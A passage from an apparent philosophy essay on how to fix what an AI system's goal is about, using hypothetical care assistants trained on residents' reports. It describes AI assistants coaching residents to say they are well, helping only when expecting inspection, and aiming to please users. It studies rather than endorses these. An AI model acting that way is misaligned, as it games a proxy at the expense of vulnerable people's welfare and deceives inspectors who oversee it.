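Even if the content is indeterminate, the assistant will still choose between helping and coaching. Its choices may also narrow down what the content could be. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore pellets after it hears the pop of a pellet gun. If its state were about small, dark, moving things, the frog would now be failing to notice some of them, even though it had become better at catching food. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies or food all along. Bergman credits Schulte with another possibility, that the content changed as the frog learned. More generally, Bergman argues that a state's content becomes more determinate as the state takes part in more inferences.

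Bergman applies this to states such as beliefs and leaves desires aside, so applying it to goals extends the idea. If that extension is sound, an assistant's goal is more clearly about welfare if it learns to discount coached answers, and more clearly about reports if it learns to coach residents.

### Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a good explanation must be reasonably accurate, easy to use, and able to make predictions in a wide range of circumstances. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but predicts almost nothing. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" also predicts that she will probably stop after several cups and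 may want more tomorrow. Interpretationism doesn't require each desire to match a particular state inside the system.

Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Beliefs and desires therefore have to be attributed together, which makes a goal harder to identify. We would expect the assistant to coach residents if it wanted them to say yes, but also if it wanted them to be well and believed that saying yes makes people well.

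Other behaviour can favour one of these explanations. Suppose the assistant also predicts that coached residents will leave their dinners uneaten, and writes that their answers reveal little about how they are doing. The second explanation then needs a long list of exceptions to the strange belief, while the first needs none, so we can conclude that the assistant wants reports.

On this view, a system is aligned if the best explanation of its behaviour, including what it would do in circumstances that haven't arisen, is that it aims at the target. The two identical assistants must then have the same goal if we judge them over the same circumstances. If two explanations of all this behaviour are equally good, there is no further fact about which goal the system has.

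That doesn't make alignment easy to check. If an assistant helped residents only when it expected an inspection, inspectors would wrongly conclude that it wanted the residents to fare well. That desire wouldn't predict what it did on other evenings. Lederman and Mahowald stress that people can be mistaken about which explanations are good.

Language models create another difficulty because a small change to a prompt can greatly change their behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires. If so, a language model could be aligned in one conversation and not in the next. They also suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the variation. That goal would be about a proxy whenever what pleases the user isn't what helps them. They also discuss the possibility that training, developers' instructions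 and users' requests leave a mix of tendencies with no clear overall goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationism with *representationalism*, which requires an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing behaviour. Representationalists can look inside a network for evidence that its behaviour hasn't yet revealed, but they still need a theory of content to determine what the states they find represent. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention that language models may differ so much from familiar minds that our concepts don't determinately apply to them, in which case it might be better to design new ones.

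### Three care assistants

These positions give different verdicts on the following assistants, all trained on residents' reports:

- **The assistant with notes** met only candid residents in training, so welfare and reports were confounded. It now meets polite ones. When their medical notes contradict their answers, it sends a nurse and gives less weight to similar answers in future.
- **The assistant with a microphone** hears each answer but discards the tone, so it doesn't represent the difference. It plans using S and has no separate estimate of welfare. It hasn't had a chance to coach residents, but would if it could.
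- **The assistant with a button** can't observe the difference. It learned about welfare from text and plans with that concept, using a fixed estimate of 0.9 that a resident who presses "yes" is well.

| What the goal is about | Assistant with notes | Assistant with a microphone | Assistant with a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the training reward alone fixes it | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| If reference maintenance fixes it | Welfare | Welfare, but only while staff keep answers honest | Welfare, but only while staff keep the estimate accurate |
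| If indeterminacy is real and inference reduces it | Mostly welfare | Both welfare and reports | Mostly welfare |
| If the best explanation of behaviour fixes it | Welfare | Reports | Welfare |

The first row assumes the argument from reward is right. The second treats the last two assistants like the battery indicator, whose connection to the charge depends on corrections that other people planned. The third extends Bergman's view from beliefs to goals.

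The positions differ most on the assistant with the microphone, but on any of them its designers should expect it to coach residents if it gets the chance. Designers who know this should fix the planner or prevent the coaching, and they can do either without settling what S refers to. A rule that allowed only assistants with goals about welfare would be harder to apply. If the training reward alone determined what a goal is about, the rule would exclude the assistant with notes, even though that assistant responds to polite residents as its designers hoped.

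The assistant with the button shows that a goal about the target can still lead to bad results. Suppose nurses become scarce, so that sending one lowers utility by 0.2 instead of 0.05. After a "yes", leaving a resident alone now has an expected utility of 0.9 and sending a nurse has 0.8, so the assistant leaves her alone. If residents then become more polite, and only 60% of those who press "yes" are well, the expected utility of leaving them alone is really 0.6. The assistant can't detect the change, so it keeps using 0.9. Of every 100 residents who press "yes", 40 are unwell and receive no nurse, even though the assistant is trying to make them well.
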